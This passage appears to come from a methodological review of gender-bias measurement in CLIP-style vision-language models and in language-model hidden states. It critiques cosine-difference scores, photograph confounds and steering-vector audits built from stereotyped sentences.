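CLIP and similar models use one network for images and another for text, and both networks place their outputs in the same space. A photograph of a dog and the caption "a dog" should get vectors with a high cosine, so researchers can measure whether the text "a doctor" is closer to pictures of men or of women. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), a study of a large set of training images for such models, summarises two early approaches. Steed and Caliskan (2021) adapted WEAT to compare images with images, and Wang et al. (2021) removed gendered words from captions and used them to search a collection of photographs. The 2025 paper reports that about 6.4 of the first 10 pictures in the second study showed men. Interpreting this figure requires knowing the share of men in the collection, since a model with no preference would also return 64% men if 64% of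 the people in the collection were men.

*Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (2025) applies the cosine-difference score to faces. For each of 120 activities and 200 occupations, it subtracts the average cosine with women's faces from the average cosine with men's. It also puts each phrase into several templates, such as "A person performing ...", and averages the vectors. This is a sensible way to reduce the effect of template wording, although an average over similar templates still contains whatever they have in common.

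Averaging the phrases does not correct for the choice of photographs, which replace the word lists. The score still depends on the difference between the average vectors of the two sets of photographs. If the men in the photographs are older on average or smile less, age and expression become part of the gender direction, and "judge" may score as male because the men look older. This problem is at least as serious as with words, because no photograph shows gender alone. A researcher can reduce it by matching the two sets for age, ethnicity, pose and background, or by repeating the test with other photographs. Different sets of photographs plausibly disagree as often as gender pairs do, but nobody can infer the rate from the results for words.

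One way to try to validate these scores is to test them on a known association. *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2025) used 50 hand-picked photographs per group and found that the word "beard" was significantly closer to the photographs of men than to those of women (p < 0.001). As the researchers had expected, the word "person" showed no significant difference between photographs of Latino and white people.

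The beard test does not show that a cosine can detect an association with something absent from the picture, such as the link between a man's face and "engineer". Many of the men presumably had beards, and CLIP is supposed to recognise what is visible. Photographs of clean-shaven men would provide a closer analogue. The result for "person" is also limited, since a sample of 50 can easily miss a small difference.

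Some of the older faults don't occur when text is used to search for images. The search needs no rule against returning its own input, because the input is text and the results are images. Photographs have no word frequency, but some kinds of picture are much more common than others in the training data. Grammar still matters on the text side if the model accepts languages in which "doctor" has masculine and feminine forms.

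### Gender directions inside language models

A large language model computes a new vector for every word at each layer. Researchers call these vectors hidden states and build gender directions from them by comparing texts about women with texts about men. The removal methods INLP and LEACE also work on hidden states.

Researchers can add a direction's vector to the hidden states of a running model and check whether the output changes, an experiment that static embeddings don't allow. This method, called steering, can show that moving along the direction affects what the model does, whereas a projection score shows only that a word lies along it. Steering improves on the older tests, but how to interpret the result still depends on what the direction contains.

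*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) uses steering to check whether a model's decisions about people depend on gender or race. It adds a gender vector at strengths from −1 to 1, in steps of 0.2, and looks for changes in the decisions. This has an advantage over swapping "he" for "she" in the text because it acts on the model's internal representation, which other clues to gender may also influence.

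One audit took its gender vector from sentences that ChatGPT had written to reflect common gender stereotypes and traits. This is the same mistake as putting "nurse" on a list of words for women, on a larger scale. Suppose that hidden states have one entry for gender and another for assertiveness, and that the stereotyped sentences average (1, −0.5) for women and (−1, 0.5) for men. Subtracting the men's average from the women's gives (2, −1), and adding this vector to a job applicant's representation makes it more female but also less assertive. If the model's decisions favor assertive applicants but don't depend on gender, they will still change, and the auditors will wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to gender.

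The final vector is selected with a separate set of validation sentences, which guards against choosing one that works only on the sentences used to build it. But the validation sentences come from the same collection and contain the same stereotypes, so a vector that mixes gender with assertiveness will pass. Sentence pairs that are identical except for "he" and "she" would give a cleaner gender direction. They could also be used to check the existing vector, by measuring how much of it remains after removing the part that the cleaner pairs explain.

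If a model treats people as less assertive when it infers that they are women, that association is part of the bias auditors are looking for, so they may not want to remove all of it. But a vector built from stereotyped sentences can already contain the association, so it can't show whether the association comes from the model. Auditors could instead add the cleaner direction to the hidden states and measure whether the model then describes the applicant as less assertive.
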